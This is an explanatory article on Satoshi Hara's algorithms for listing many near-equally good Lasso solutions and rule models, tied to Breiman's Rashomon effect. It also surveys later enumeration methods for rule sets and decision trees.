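# Satoshi Hara's work on enumerating many equally good models and explanations

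## Why one best-fitting model is not the only explanation of the data

A machine-learning method takes a table of past cases and returns a model, which predicts an outcome from the features recorded about each case. Many methods search a large family of candidate models and return the one with the best score. A second model may predict just as well from different features. For example, a hospital might find that age and blood pressure predict readmission as accurately as kidney function and the number of earlier stays. Accuracy alone then can't show which model explains the data, though people tend to assume that the features in the returned model matter and the others do not.

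Satoshi Hara, a computer scientist who works on interpretable machine learning, has addressed this question in a practical way, by computing the other good models as well and showing them to the user. From 2016 onward, he worked with Takanori Maehara and Masakazu Ishihata on algorithms that list models with different features, from the best score down. According to the University of Electro-Communications' profile, *Hara Satoshi*, he worked at IBM Research Tokyo (2013 to 2016), the National Institute of Informatics (2016 to 2017) and Osaka University (2017 to 2024), and has been a professor at the University of Electro-Communications since May 2024.

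### How the Lasso chooses between similar features

Hara's work on the problem began with the Lasso, a form of linear regression. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a prediction. The Lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

L(β) = ½‖Xβ − y‖² + ρ‖β‖₁

X is a table with one row for each of n observations and one column for each of p features. The vector y holds the n observed outcomes, β holds the p coefficients, and Xβ is the list of predictions. The first term is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. In the second term, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and ρ, a number the analyst sets at zero or above, is the penalty per unit of that sum. The total L(β) is the objective value, the score that a method optimises, and the Lasso minimises it.

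The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients make up the support, supp(β) = {i : |βᵢ| > 0}. *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection* (Hara and Maehara, 2017) describes the usual practice as taking the support of the single best solution to be the set of relevant features.

That step is unreliable when two features carry nearly the same information. The lecture slides *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019) give an example with identical features. Suppose the best-fitting model is 4x₁, and someone adds a feature x₂ that always equals x₁. Then 4x₁, 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 4x₂ all make the same predictions, and in all three the absolute coefficients sum to 4, so both parts of the objective are equal across the three models. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove more generally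 that when two columns are identical, any split of their combined weight, including all of it on either one, gives another minimum.

Real features are rarely exact copies, so small differences break the tie. Hara and Maehara (2018), in *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions*, give an example small enough to check by hand. There are two observations, both with outcome 1, and ρ is 1. The first feature equals 1 in both observations, while the second equals 1 in one and 1.025 in the other. The Lasso puts no weight on the first feature and about ½ on the second, giving an objective value of about 0.744. Putting a weight of ½ on the first feature and none on the second gives 0.750, which is less than one per cent worse.

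The first feature drops out completely, although it is almost as good, because of the condition for a minimum. This condition uses the sum, over all observations, of the feature's value times the model's remaining error. For a feature in the support, the sum equals ρ exactly, ignoring its sign. If the sum is smaller than ρ, the feature gets a coefficient of zero. In the example, the first feature's sum is about 0.988, just over one per cent below the threshold of 1, so its coefficient is zero, the same as for a feature unrelated to the outcome.

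A slightly different sample could have reversed the choice. Kempe and Rosenberg point out that minor changes in the data can change the Lasso solution drastically when features are strongly correlated. This is common in genetics. Zou and Hastie note that a study may have thousands of genes and fewer than a hundred samples, and that genes on the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. They proposed the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. The squared penalty is 16 for 4x₁ but only 8 for 2x₁ + 2x₂, so it favors the even split, and correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. This avoids the arbitrary choice within a group of similar features but still gives the user only one model.

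Hara's own starting point was a less statistical concern, whether experts would trust a model. *Finding Alternate Features in Lasso* (Hara and Maehara, 2016) observes that domain experts usually expect certain features to matter. If the model omits those features, the experts will not trust it or use it, however well it predicts. Showing them that an expected feature would have worked almost as well as a similar one the model selected may remove their objection.

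### Rule lists and rule sets

Models made of if-then conditions raise the same difficulty in a form that needs no algebra. Hara and Ishihata (2018), in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models*, work with two kinds. A rule list reads as "if, else if, else", and the first condition that matches a case decides the prediction. A rule set predicts "yes" when any one of its conditions holds, so the order of the conditions is irrelevant. They print an example of each, learned from the same criminal records (the COMPAS data), to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years:

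- **Rule list:** if the person is male and has any juvenile crimes, predict yes; else if the person has more than three priors, predict yes; else predict no.
- **Rule set:** predict yes if the person is male and the current charge is a felony, or if the person has more than three priors.

The support of a rule model is the set of conditions it uses. These two supports share the condition on priors but differ in their second condition. For a man with two priors, no juvenile record and a current felony charge, the rule list predicts that he will not reoffend, and the rule set predicts that he will. If he had a juvenile crime and a misdemeanour charge instead, both predictions would flip. Someone who saw only the rule list would conclude that a man's juvenile record matters, while someone who saw only the rule set would conclude that the seriousness of the current charge does.

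The pair illustrates the point, but the two models are not quite comparable because their learning methods optimise different things. The rule list maximises accuracy minus a penalty for length, while the rule set maximises the share of actual reoffenders that its conditions identify. For both, unlike the Lasso, a higher objective value is better. But Hara and Ishihata also found several models of almost equal quality within each type, and these can be compared directly because they share an objective.

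### Breiman and the Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman had already named this phenomenon in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). The paper divides statisticians into two cultures. The first assumes that a particular kind of random process generated the data, estimates the parameters of that process, and draws conclusions from them. The second treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how accurately it predicts. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he argued for the second.

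One of his arguments was that many good models exist. Suppose two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard tests of fit, but they give different pictures of how nature produced the data. The tests cannot settle which picture is right, because they show only whether a model passes or fails.

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and later tell a court very different stories about it. He meant that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate. His main example is choosing five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible subsets. Analysts usually keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, but many others generally have a sum within 1% of that. Breiman gives three possible equations,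 each with five variables. Only one variable appears in two of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

The effect also occurs with decision trees and neural networks. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. These examples come from one statistician's practice, not a survey, but Breiman also quotes Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who warned in 1989 that data often support several models almost equally.

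Later work has mostly supported Breiman's view. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that researchers can now compute or represent whole collections of good models for some model types, and that a wide variety of datasets admit many very different good models. She links the effect to noise, where cases with identical features can have different outcomes. Noise makes models perform worse on new data, which forces analysts to use simpler families of models, and a larger fraction of the models in those families look about equally good. Breiman worked on noisy problems, such as forecasting ozone levels. The effect may be weaker when the features determine the outcome, as in deciding whether a photograph contains a chair.

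### The Rashomon set

To count or search the good models, one needs a definition of "about equally good". Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, give one in a study of fairwashing, the practice of giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. Hara is a co-author. Their Rashomon set contains every model f in a chosen class that satisfies

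L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) L(f*)

Here L is the loss, a measure of error on the data, f* is a reference model, typically the best one available, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. If the reference model has a loss of 0.200 and τ is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.210, so a model with a loss of 0.208 belongs to the set and a model with a loss of 0.215 does not. Raising τ to 0.10 moves the cut-off to 0.220, which admits both models, and lowering it to 0.02 moves the cut-off to 0.204, which excludes both. The analyst has to choose τ, because the data do not determine how much extra loss is negligible for the purpose at hand. Any statement that a problem has "many good models" depends on that choice.

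Which models count as equally good also depends on the form of the tolerance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) adds a fixed amount ε to the reference loss instead of a percentage. For a reference loss of 0.200, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05 both give a cutoff of 0.210. If the reference loss is only 0.020, the percentage cutoff is 0.021, while the fixed cutoff is 0.030, which is 50% above the reference loss. The paper also distinguishes models that do well in the sample from those that would do well in the whole population, since a model can do well in the sample by luck.

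Hara and his co-authors study a similar set of near-optimal models, whose objective value, including the penalty, is within a stated tolerance of the best. In the two-feature example above, Hara and Maehara allow an extra 0.025, which admits (½, 0) alongside (0, ½). It also admits (0, 0.49), (0, 0.495) and infinitely many others that use the same feature as the optimum and give the same explanation. Enumeration, as their 2017 paper defines it, avoids this repetition by listing only models with different supports, in order of objective value.

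### Why list the alternatives

The two enumeration papers do not appear to have grown out of Breiman's essay. Neither the 2017 paper on the Lasso nor the 2018 paper on rules cites it or uses the word "Rashomon", though the 2018 paper does cite a book on decision trees that Breiman co-wrote in 1984. Hara and Maehara take their precedents from fields where people had long wanted more than one solution to an optimisation problem, including network routing, energy-system design and computational biology.

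Hara and Maehara's first reason for wanting a list of solutions is that the formula only approximates the real task. A biologist wants to find the genes that control flowering, but the Lasso minimises squared error plus a penalty. The solution that best fits the formula is probably a good one for the biologist, but one further down the list may be better. Some requirements are also too vague or complicated to write into the formula. A doctor may recognise an unworkable model on sight without being able to state in advance what makes it unworkable, so it is easier to let the doctor choose from a list. Hara and Maehara also give a theoretical reason. The Lasso is sure to find the true features only under certain conditions, which strong correlation between features can violate. When those conditions fail, the other solutions give more chances of finding the true features.

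Hara and Ishihata keep the idea of choosing a model that suits the user's knowledge and add a scientific use for having several models. Models that fit almost equally well can serve as rival hypotheses about the mechanism behind the data, and later studies can test them.

This last use seems the most secure, because it does not rely on the same data to choose between models that fit those data equally well. A new experiment can help choose between them. Choosing from the list is harder to defend as a way of finding the true explanation. Hara and Maehara acknowledge that enumeration alone cannot identify which listed solution has the true features, and that the user needs another criterion, such as test error or interpretability. If the criterion is agreement with what an expert already believes, a long list makes it easy to find a model that agrees, whether or not the expert is right.

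## Listing alternative Lasso solutions, 2016 to 2019

An expert who notices that a Lasso model left out a familiar feature may want to know whether it could have replaced one of the selected features. In 2016, Hara and Maehara gave a quick way to check. They set the coefficient of a selected feature i to zero, hold the other coefficients at their Lasso values, and find the best coefficient for an unselected feature j. If that coefficient is not zero, j is an alternate for i. They score the swap by how much it raises the objective value, so a low score means that j is a close substitute for i.

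They tried this on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. The first task was to tell posts about IBM PC hardware from posts about Mac hardware by their words. Because this is classification, they replaced the squared error with the logistic loss, which is high when a model gives the correct category a low probability. The data had 1,168 posts and 11,648 words, and the Lasso selected 39 of the words. Trying every swap would mean solving about 450,000 small optimisation problems (39 × 11,609). But they could use the condition for a minimum to tell in advance when j's coefficient would be zero, which ruled out all but 53 pairs. The alternates made sense, such as "610" for "centris", since the Centris 610 was a Mac model.

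The second task was to tell medical posts from posts about space. The 31 selected words included "gordon", and its alternates included "banks", "skepticism" and "shameful". These words came from the email signature of Gordon Banks, which appeared often in the medical group and included a maxim about skepticism. The 12 closest alternates all came from that signature, too many to be a coincidence, though "gordon" alone could have been one. The model had learned to recognise one person's signature, so it might do poorly on posts without it. This use of alternates doesn't depend on an expert's prior beliefs either, since anyone can look for the signature in the posts.

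The method replaces only one feature at a time. It also overestimates how much a swap raises the objective value, because it doesn't readjust the other coefficients afterwards, which could only lower that value. *FasterRisk* (2022), which builds simple risk scores, also swaps one feature at a time because this takes little computation, but it readjusts the coefficients after each swap.

### The enumeration algorithm

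The 2017 algorithm lists whole solutions, so several features can change at once. Hara and Maehara adapted a scheme that Eugene Lawler published in 1972 for finding the k best solutions to a problem, such as the k shortest routes through a network. It works as follows:

1. Solve the Lasso with all features allowed. Put the solution in a heap, a data structure that keeps the candidate with the lowest objective value on top.
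2. Remove the top candidate and add it to the list, unless it is already there.
3. For each feature that this solution uses, forbid that feature as well as those already forbidden for this candidate. Solve the Lasso again and put the result in the heap.
4. Return to step 2 until the list is long enough.

Forbidding a feature that the solution doesn't use would leave the solution unchanged, so step 3 skips unused features. Forbidding feature 1 and then feature 2 leads to the same problem as forbidding them in the reverse order, so the algorithm records which features earlier branches have covered and does not forbid them again.

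The algorithm outputs solutions from best to worst. This works because forbidding a feature only removes possible solutions, so it can never improve the best objective value. Each new candidate is therefore no better than the one it came from. When the algorithm takes the top candidate from the heap, every solution it has yet to compute will come from that candidate or another in the heap, so none can beat the top one.

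The two-feature example from the previous section shows the whole process. Its columns are (1, 1) and (1, 1.025), both outcomes are 1, and ρ is 1. For a single feature with column x, the lowest objective value here is 1 − (xᵀy − 1)² / (2‖x‖²), where xᵀy is the sum of each feature value times its outcome and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values. This is 1 − 1.025²/4.10125 for feature 2 and 1 − 1/4 for feature 1.

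| Features allowed | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Objective value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0.49985) | 0.7438 |
| 1 only | (0.5, 0) | 0.7500 |
| None | (0, 0) | 1.0000 |

The first solution uses feature 2, so the algorithm forbids that feature and finds a second solution, which uses feature 1. Forbidding feature 1 as well leaves only the empty model as the third solution. It is a third worse than the second, so the model needs one of the two features, but which one makes little difference.

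No solution on the list uses both features, because there is no best model among those that use exactly these two. Adding a tiny weight on feature 1 to the first solution makes it slightly worse, and a smaller nonzero weight is always better. Hara and Maehara therefore look for the best solution that uses only allowed features, but not necessarily all of them.

The algorithm spends most of its time solving the Lasso, about once for every feature in every listed solution. Listing 50 solutions with 45 features each would take roughly 2,250 solves. A quick test avoids some of them. Before solving a new problem, the algorithm searches the heap for a solution that uses only allowed features, then checks whether it meets the Lasso's condition for a minimum on all the allowed features. If so, the old solution also solves the new problem.

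### When the list contains the true features

Hara and Maehara also prove when the list will contain the true features. They assume that y = Xβ° + w, where w is random noise and β° has nonzero coefficients only for the few true features. Under their conditions, L(β°) ≤ γL(β*) for some γ ≥ 1, where L is the Lasso objective and β* is the ordinary Lasso solution. If the list continues until the objective reaches γL(β*), it includes a solution that uses no false features and that the algorithm found while all the true features were still allowed.

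That solution could still leave out some true features. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, it includes every true feature whose coefficient satisfies

|β°ᵢ| > 2ρ‖(Xₛᵀ Xₛ)⁻¹‖∞

Here Xₛ contains only the columns of the true features, XₛᵀXₛ must be invertible, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. If every true coefficient is above this threshold, the solution has exactly the true support.

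The number γ measures how easily false features can imitate true ones. Consider any change u to the coefficients that leaves the predictions almost the same. The total change on the true features must be less than γ times the total change on the others:

‖u(true)‖₁ < γ‖u(other)‖₁

Suppose the true model is x₁ + x₂, and a false feature x₃ always equals their sum. The Lasso selects x₃ because its penalty is ρ instead of 2ρ. Replacing x₃ with x₁ + x₂ changes the true coefficients by 2 in total and the false one by 1, so γ must be greater than 2. The true support is second on the list if these are the only three features, but many other solutions could come before it if there are thousands.

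Strongly correlated features make γ large because they allow many such replacements. A small ρ can also make γ large, because the Lasso solution can then fit the noise and have a much smaller error than the true model. If the true model's error vector is three times as long as the Lasso solution's, γ must be at least 9. Simulations with ten features, two of them true, agreed with this analysis. A few solutions were enough when ρ was above 0.01n, where n is the number of observations, but the number needed rose as ρ fell or the features became more correlated.

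The theorem is most useful when γ is close to 1 and the list is short. Ten features have only 1,024 possible supports, and a complete list always contains the best solution restricted to the true features, so finding it there is not very informative. Users cannot calculate γ for real data because it depends on the true features, which are unknown. Even if the list contains the right solution, users need another criterion to identify it.

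### Experiments on plants and newsgroups

For the real data, Hara and Maehara changed the algorithm to forbid only features whose coefficients were larger than a threshold η. Forbidding a feature with a coefficient close to zero gives almost the same solution with a different support. The change removes many uninteresting solutions, but the list is no longer complete.

The first dataset described thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), and the outcome was the activity of FLC, a gene related to flowering. The paper calls the 216,130 features genes, but they are single-letter DNA variants, and *AGNEP*, another analysis of the dataset, describes them that way. The experiment used 134 of the 167 samples for training and 33 for testing.

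The objective values of the top 50 solutions were all within 0.05% of the best, and their test errors were within 2% of the Lasso solution's. Solutions after the 30th had lower test errors than the Lasso solution. The 34th dropped eight of the Lasso solution's 45 features and added two, for a total of 39. Hara and Maehara conclude that enumeration found a better solution, but the evidence for this is weak. A difference of up to 2% on 33 samples could come from one or two of them, and the paper reports only one random split. Picking the best of 50 solutions by test error also favors those that did well on the test samples by chance.

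The results are better evidence that many models are about equally good than that the list contains the true features, which they do not show. The theorem covers a list that stops 0.05% above the optimum only if γ is at most 1.0005, which is hard to meet when there are far more features than samples.

The second experiment returned to the IBM and Mac posts, with 777 more for testing. The top 50 solutions had objective values within 2% of the best, and test error rose by at most 4%. Hara and Maehara reduced the differences from the Lasso solution to eight basic replacements, which fall into five groups by the words added:

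| Topic | Words added | Words removed | Number of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | "610" | "pc" and "centris" | 1 |
| Mac | "clock" and "040" | "centris" and "quadra" | 1 |
| IBM | "drive" | any one of "controller", "ide" and "bios" | 3 |
| IBM | "drive" and "os" | "dos" | 1 |
| IBM | "drive" and "disk" | "controller" and "bios", plus either "help" or "windows" | 2 |

They describe the solutions as meaningful and diverse. The replacements are plausible, and some swap several words at once, which the 2016 method could not do. But six of the eight add "drive", so the solutions are much less varied than one would expect from a set of 50.

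### Too many similar solutions

By 2018, Hara and Maehara considered the main practical problem with enumeration to be that the algorithm lists all combinations of highly correlated features. Ten pairs of nearly identical features, for example, would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 almost equally good supports just from choosing one feature in each pair.

Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, limit the number of features directly instead of using the Lasso penalty. Their algorithm divides the possible supports into groups and calculates a lower bound on the objective value in each. It discards a group only when the bound shows that no member can be within the chosen tolerance of the best value, so the final collection is provably complete. Liu and Lodi warn that even with faster computation, a large tolerance can produce too many supports to list, and they offer the best N instead.

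They also summarized the list by counting how often each feature appears. In one simulation with 1,000 correlated features, they kept the best 1,000 supports. The most frequent features closely matched the true ones, except that feature 599 appeared in place of its neighbor, feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests they were nearly interchangeable.

Hara and Maehara's own answer in 2018 was to choose a small number of very different solutions. They start with the near-optimal set B(ν) = {β : L(β) ≤ ν}, where ν is slightly above the best objective value. This set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of its members is also a member. A few well-placed solutions and all their weighted averages, known as their convex hull, can therefore approximate the whole set. The method has two steps:

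1. **Sample extreme points.** Choose a random direction and find the near-optimal solution farthest in that direction. The Lasso penalty gives the set corners at sparse solutions, so the search often ends at one. Repeat this many times.
2. **Select greedily.** Start with one sampled solution, then keep adding the one farthest from the convex hull of those already chosen.

In the two-feature example, four points were enough to approximate the set well. The general guarantee for the second step is loose. If some number of sampled points can approximate the rest to within a distance of 0.001, greedy selection is guaranteed only to reach an error on the order of 0.1, using about 100 times as many points.

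Hara and Maehara compared 500 solutions from each method on the newsgroup posts. The convex hull solutions used 889 different words, compared with 39 for plain enumeration and 63 for the version that skips similar solutions. The Lasso solution alone had used 39 words in the earlier experiments, so the plain enumeration solutions apparently differed only in which of those words they dropped. The convex hull method also found "macintosh", an obviously relevant word that the other two methods missed.

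Some of this variety comes from accepting worse models. The sampled solutions lie on the edge of the near-optimal set, where the objective value is 5% above the best. Their test accuracy ranged from 77% to 83%, compared with 81% for the Lasso solution. The least accurate one made about a fifth more errors than the Lasso solution.

The count of 889 words is also a poor measure of how many words are relevant, because any tolerance allows a small coefficient on a useless feature. In the two-feature example, the tolerance of 0.025 would allow a coefficient of almost 0.025 on a third feature unrelated to the outcome.

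*Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (Pantazis, Lagani and colleagues, 2018) raises this concern about tolerances and avoids it by allowing only the features in one reference Lasso solution. The method searches for coefficient changes that barely affect the predictions, and follows them until some coefficients reach zero. A solution counts as equivalent if its training error is at most 1% higher than the reference solution's. Restricting the features keeps the models sparse, but the method can't find a good feature that the reference solution left out. In the two-feature example, it would never find feature 1. Hara and Maehara object to this limitation. Pantazis and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing the reference solution for its predictive accuracy, because solutions chosen this way tend to include many features.

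Their experiments give firmer evidence that the alternatives predict equally well. They divided each of nine datasets in half, trained on each half in turn and tested on the other, which always had at least 51 samples. They found more than one solution in 16 of the 18 cases, and 81 in one case. The standard deviation in test performance among solutions was typically about 1% of the average. The number of solutions was less stable. An ovarian cancer dataset gave 17 from one half and three from the other.

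### An application to jaw surgery

Enumeration has also been used in surgical planning. Surgeons can rebuild a lower jaw with pieces of the patient's fibula, a bone in the lower leg, and must decide whether to use one, two or three pieces. In *Enumerated sparse extraction of important surgical planning features for mandibular reconstruction*, Nagai, Nakao and colleagues (2020) tried to predict an oral surgeon's choices in 232 plans for 29 patients. They started with 49 anatomically meaningful distances and angles and wanted a small set that surgeons could understand.

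They extended Hara and Maehara's algorithm to three categories and listed 10,000 solutions for each number of features from one to seven. The best set of seven features matched the surgeon's choice in 87.50% of the plans, the same rate as all 49 features. The seven most important features from a single Lasso solution matched it in 82.33%.

The difference amounts to 12 of the 232 plans, and the comparison favors enumeration because Nagai and colleagues compared the most accurate of 10,000 solutions with a single Lasso solution. They describe no separate test data, so some of the advantage may come from having so many chances to fit the same plans. Each patient contributed eight plans, one for each possible area of bone removal, so the 232 plans provide less independent evidence than 232 separate patients would.

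## Listing alternative rule models, 2018 to 2026

A computer can find the best Lasso solution fairly easily, but finding the best rule model is much harder. A rule set is a selection from a pool of candidate conditions, and a pool of 155 conditions allows about 23 million sets of four. Solvers therefore often return a model that is only guaranteed to be fairly close to the best. Hara and Ishihata designed their 2018 method to work with such solvers.

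They describe a solver by its approximation ratio α, a number between 0 and 1. The model it returns always has at least α times the best possible objective value, so a solver with α = 1 is exact. For rule lists they use CORELS, an exact solver from 2017. For rule sets they use a greedy method with a ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. It repeatedly adds the condition that identifies the most positive cases (those whose right answer is "yes") not yet covered.

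### The approximate algorithm

Suppose there are six positive cases and a rule set may use two of these three conditions:

- **A** covers cases 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- **B** covers cases 1, 2 and 3.
- **C** covers cases 4, 5 and 6.

The greedy method starts with A, which covers the most cases. Adding either B or C covers one more, so the method ends with five. The best choice is B and C, which together cover all six.

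Hara and Ishihata's first algorithm applies the remove-and-re-solve scheme from the Lasso work to any solver whose answer stays the same when unused conditions are removed from the pool. In the example, it first lists A and B, with a value of 5/6. Removing A from the pool gives B and C, with a value of 1, and removing B gives A and C, with 5/6, so the algorithm lists the best rule set, B and C, second.

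Because such mistakes are possible, Hara and Ishihata guarantee only that the list is α-correct, which means two things:

- **Order:** if model m comes before model m′, then f(m) ≥ αf(m′), where f is the objective value.
- **No omissions:** if the list contains a model m′ and αf(m) > f(m′), then it also contains m, provided that the solver returns m for some set of allowed conditions.

With α = 0.63, a list that contains a model with a value of 0.60 includes every model above about 0.95 that the solver can return, but may still lack one at 0.90. With α = 1, models are listed in exact order of value, so the list can omit models that tie with its lowest value but none with a higher value.

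The order guarantee follows by the same reasoning as for the Lasso, but allows for the solver's error. After the algorithm removes a model with a value of 0.60 from the top of the heap, a later model could exceed 0.95 only if the solver had failed to meet its guarantee on a candidate it had already returned.

### The exact algorithm

The first algorithm would be exact if it used an exact solver, but for rule sets each new run would repeat much of the previous search. Hara and Ishihata's second algorithm avoids this repetition by building all the rule sets in one search, adding one condition at a time.

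It relies on the objective being submodular, which means that a condition adds no more to a larger rule set than to a smaller one contained in it. In the example, B adds three cases to an empty rule set but only one to a rule set that already contains A, because cases 2 and 3 overlap. Adding up the separate gains of several conditions can therefore overestimate their joint gain but never underestimate it. This gives an upper bound on what each unfinished rule set can become:

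| Rule set so far | Cases covered | Best separate gains still possible | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The algorithm always extends the rule set with the highest bound. Extending B with C gives a finished rule set that covers six cases. No other bound is higher than six, so the algorithm lists this rule set as the best. It then extends A and lists the two rule sets that cover five. The order is exact, but the search can be too slow for large problems.

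### Experiments on criminal records and mushrooms

Hara and Ishihata trained models on 6,489 people from the COMPAS criminal records and tested them on 721. The rule lists drew on 155 candidate conditions, and the search ran out of candidates after 40 lists. They also listed the top 50 rule sets of up to two conditions, and the approximate algorithm gave the same results as the exact one. In both experiments, the first few models were about as accurate on the test data as the best one.

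The second dataset described 8,124 mushrooms, and the task was to identify the poisonous ones. CORELS needed too much memory to find even one optimal rule list. For rule sets of up to four conditions, 40 of the 50 models on the approximate list were also on the exact list. The approximate list was slightly out of order but still met its guarantee, as any order would have, because all the values were between 0.985 and 1. The overlap of 40 models is better evidence that the approximate algorithm works well in practice.

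Four of the mushroom rule sets had a perfect objective value of 1. Hara and Ishihata conclude that these four explain the training data equally well, but the objective measures only how many poisonous mushrooms a rule set identifies, not how many edible ones it misclassifies as poisonous. Over 90% of the training mushrooms matching each candidate condition were poisonous, which limited such errors, but the four rule sets could still differ in how many they made.

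### Good models that the method leaves out

The 2018 method gets only one model from the solver for each set of allowed conditions, so it can miss other good ones. In the COMPAS experiment, each extra rule lowered a rule list's objective value by 0.015. If adding a rule with a second condition raised accuracy by one percentage point, the longer list's objective value would be 0.005 lower than the shorter one's. Given both conditions, the solver would return the shorter list, and the method would never find the longer one. Leaving out such lists helps avoid near-duplicates, but makes the method unsuitable for counting good models.

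In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) aimed to find all the good rule lists. Their algorithm, CorelsEnum, builds each list one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once its rules have made too many errors. On the COMPAS training data, it found 23,354 rule lists in 1,058 seconds, while their version of the 2018 method found 40 in 6,021 seconds.

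These numbers exaggerate the difference. Mata and colleagues used only 64 of the 155 conditions and allowed at most two per list, which left about 33,000 possible lists, and CorelsEnum returned most of them. They also set no limit on error for this comparison. The best list was wrong for 34.8% of people, while always predicting "no" was wrong for 44.8%. Only 5,679 lists were within nine percentage points of the best. That is still far more than 40, but the rest of the 23,354 were little better than always predicting "no", or worse.

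The comparison of speed is less certain. Mata and colleagues say the 2018 method stopped at 40 models because it ran out of time, whereas Hara and Ishihata say they had no candidates left. If Mata and colleagues' run had also exhausted its candidates, more time would not have helped. Their pseudocode for the 2018 method also leaves out the step that skips repeated subproblems, an omission that may have slowed it down. In their experiment, the top 40 models from the two methods had the same objective values, so the results do not show that the 2018 method misses the very best lists.

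### Counting and sampling rule sets

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) developed similar methods for rule sets in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*. Their objective counts false alarms and misses and adds a penalty for each rule. Adding a rule never removes a false alarm, so once a rule set's false alarms and penalties exceed the limit on the objective, the algorithm can discard it and any set made by adding rules to it.

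When there are too many rule sets to list, they estimate the number from a random sample. They pick a random group of rules and keep only the rule sets that use an odd number of them, or only those that use an even number. Each such test removes about half of the rule sets. If 50 are left after ten tests, the estimate is 50 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200. They repeat this with other random groups and take the median estimate.

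On a small credit-scoring problem, sampling gave an estimate of 2,810 models, and the true number was 2,807. Listing them all took 0.07 seconds, the estimate took 1.6 seconds, and a general-purpose solver took 19 seconds. Sampling saves time only when the limit is loose and the collection is very large.

Ciaperoni and colleagues explored collections of up to 100 million rule sets, but many of these were not good models. In their main COMPAS tests, the upper limit on the objective ranged from 0.5 to 1.1. A model that always predicts "no" has a value of about 0.45, so it would qualify under even the strictest limit. The size of the collections therefore shows how many rule sets the algorithms can handle, but it is not a measure of how many good explanations the data allow.

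They also criticise the 2018 method for ignoring false positives and note that Hara and Ishihata used it to list no more than 50 models. They say their own method lists the best 50 rule sets on COMPAS in about the time the 2018 method takes to find one, but acknowledge that the two methods are not directly comparable because they solve different problems.

Rule models remain difficult to enumerate. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that existing methods become much slower as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules or the allowed number of rules grows. *Falling Trees* (2026) found no existing method for enumerating falling rule lists, in which the estimated risk decreases from each rule to the next, so it created a baseline to compare with its own method. The baseline builds lists at random and keeps those close enough to a good reference list.

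### Faster methods for decision trees

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or a prediction. Hara and Ishihata left trees out because Ruggieri had already published an enumeration algorithm for them in 2017. Later work on trees is also relevant to rule lists, since a rule list is a tree in which every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a prediction.

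*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) found that searching for many good trees by running an ordinary solver on different random samples of the data mostly produced duplicates or trees outside the Rashomon set. Its own algorithm, TreeFARMS, is guaranteed to find every tree in the set, but the user must choose a tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is too large, there may be billions of trees.

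Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, list trees from best to worst instead, so the user can stop at any point. Their algorithm, SORTD, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question and combines them as needed. Suppose the left subtrees have values of 0.10 and 0.40, and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree then has a value of 0.20, the second 0.42 and the third 0.50. In tests on 30 datasets with up to a million trees, most runs took less than ten seconds, even when trees could be five questions deep. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. Arslan and colleagues cite Hara and Ishihata's paper as earlier work on rule sets but do not compare the methods.

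The fastest recent methods give up the guarantee of finding every tree. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use a quick method to complete the tree below each possible question, and discard the question if the result is over the limit. This can lose a good tree if the quick method does badly on it. On 22 datasets where they knew the full set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. These are some of their run times for trees up to five questions deep, with objective values within 3% of the best:

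| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | Did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Did not finish | Did not finish |

"Did not finish" means the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. A modified version of PRAXIS is guaranteed to find every rule list in the Rashomon set, for the given features and depth.

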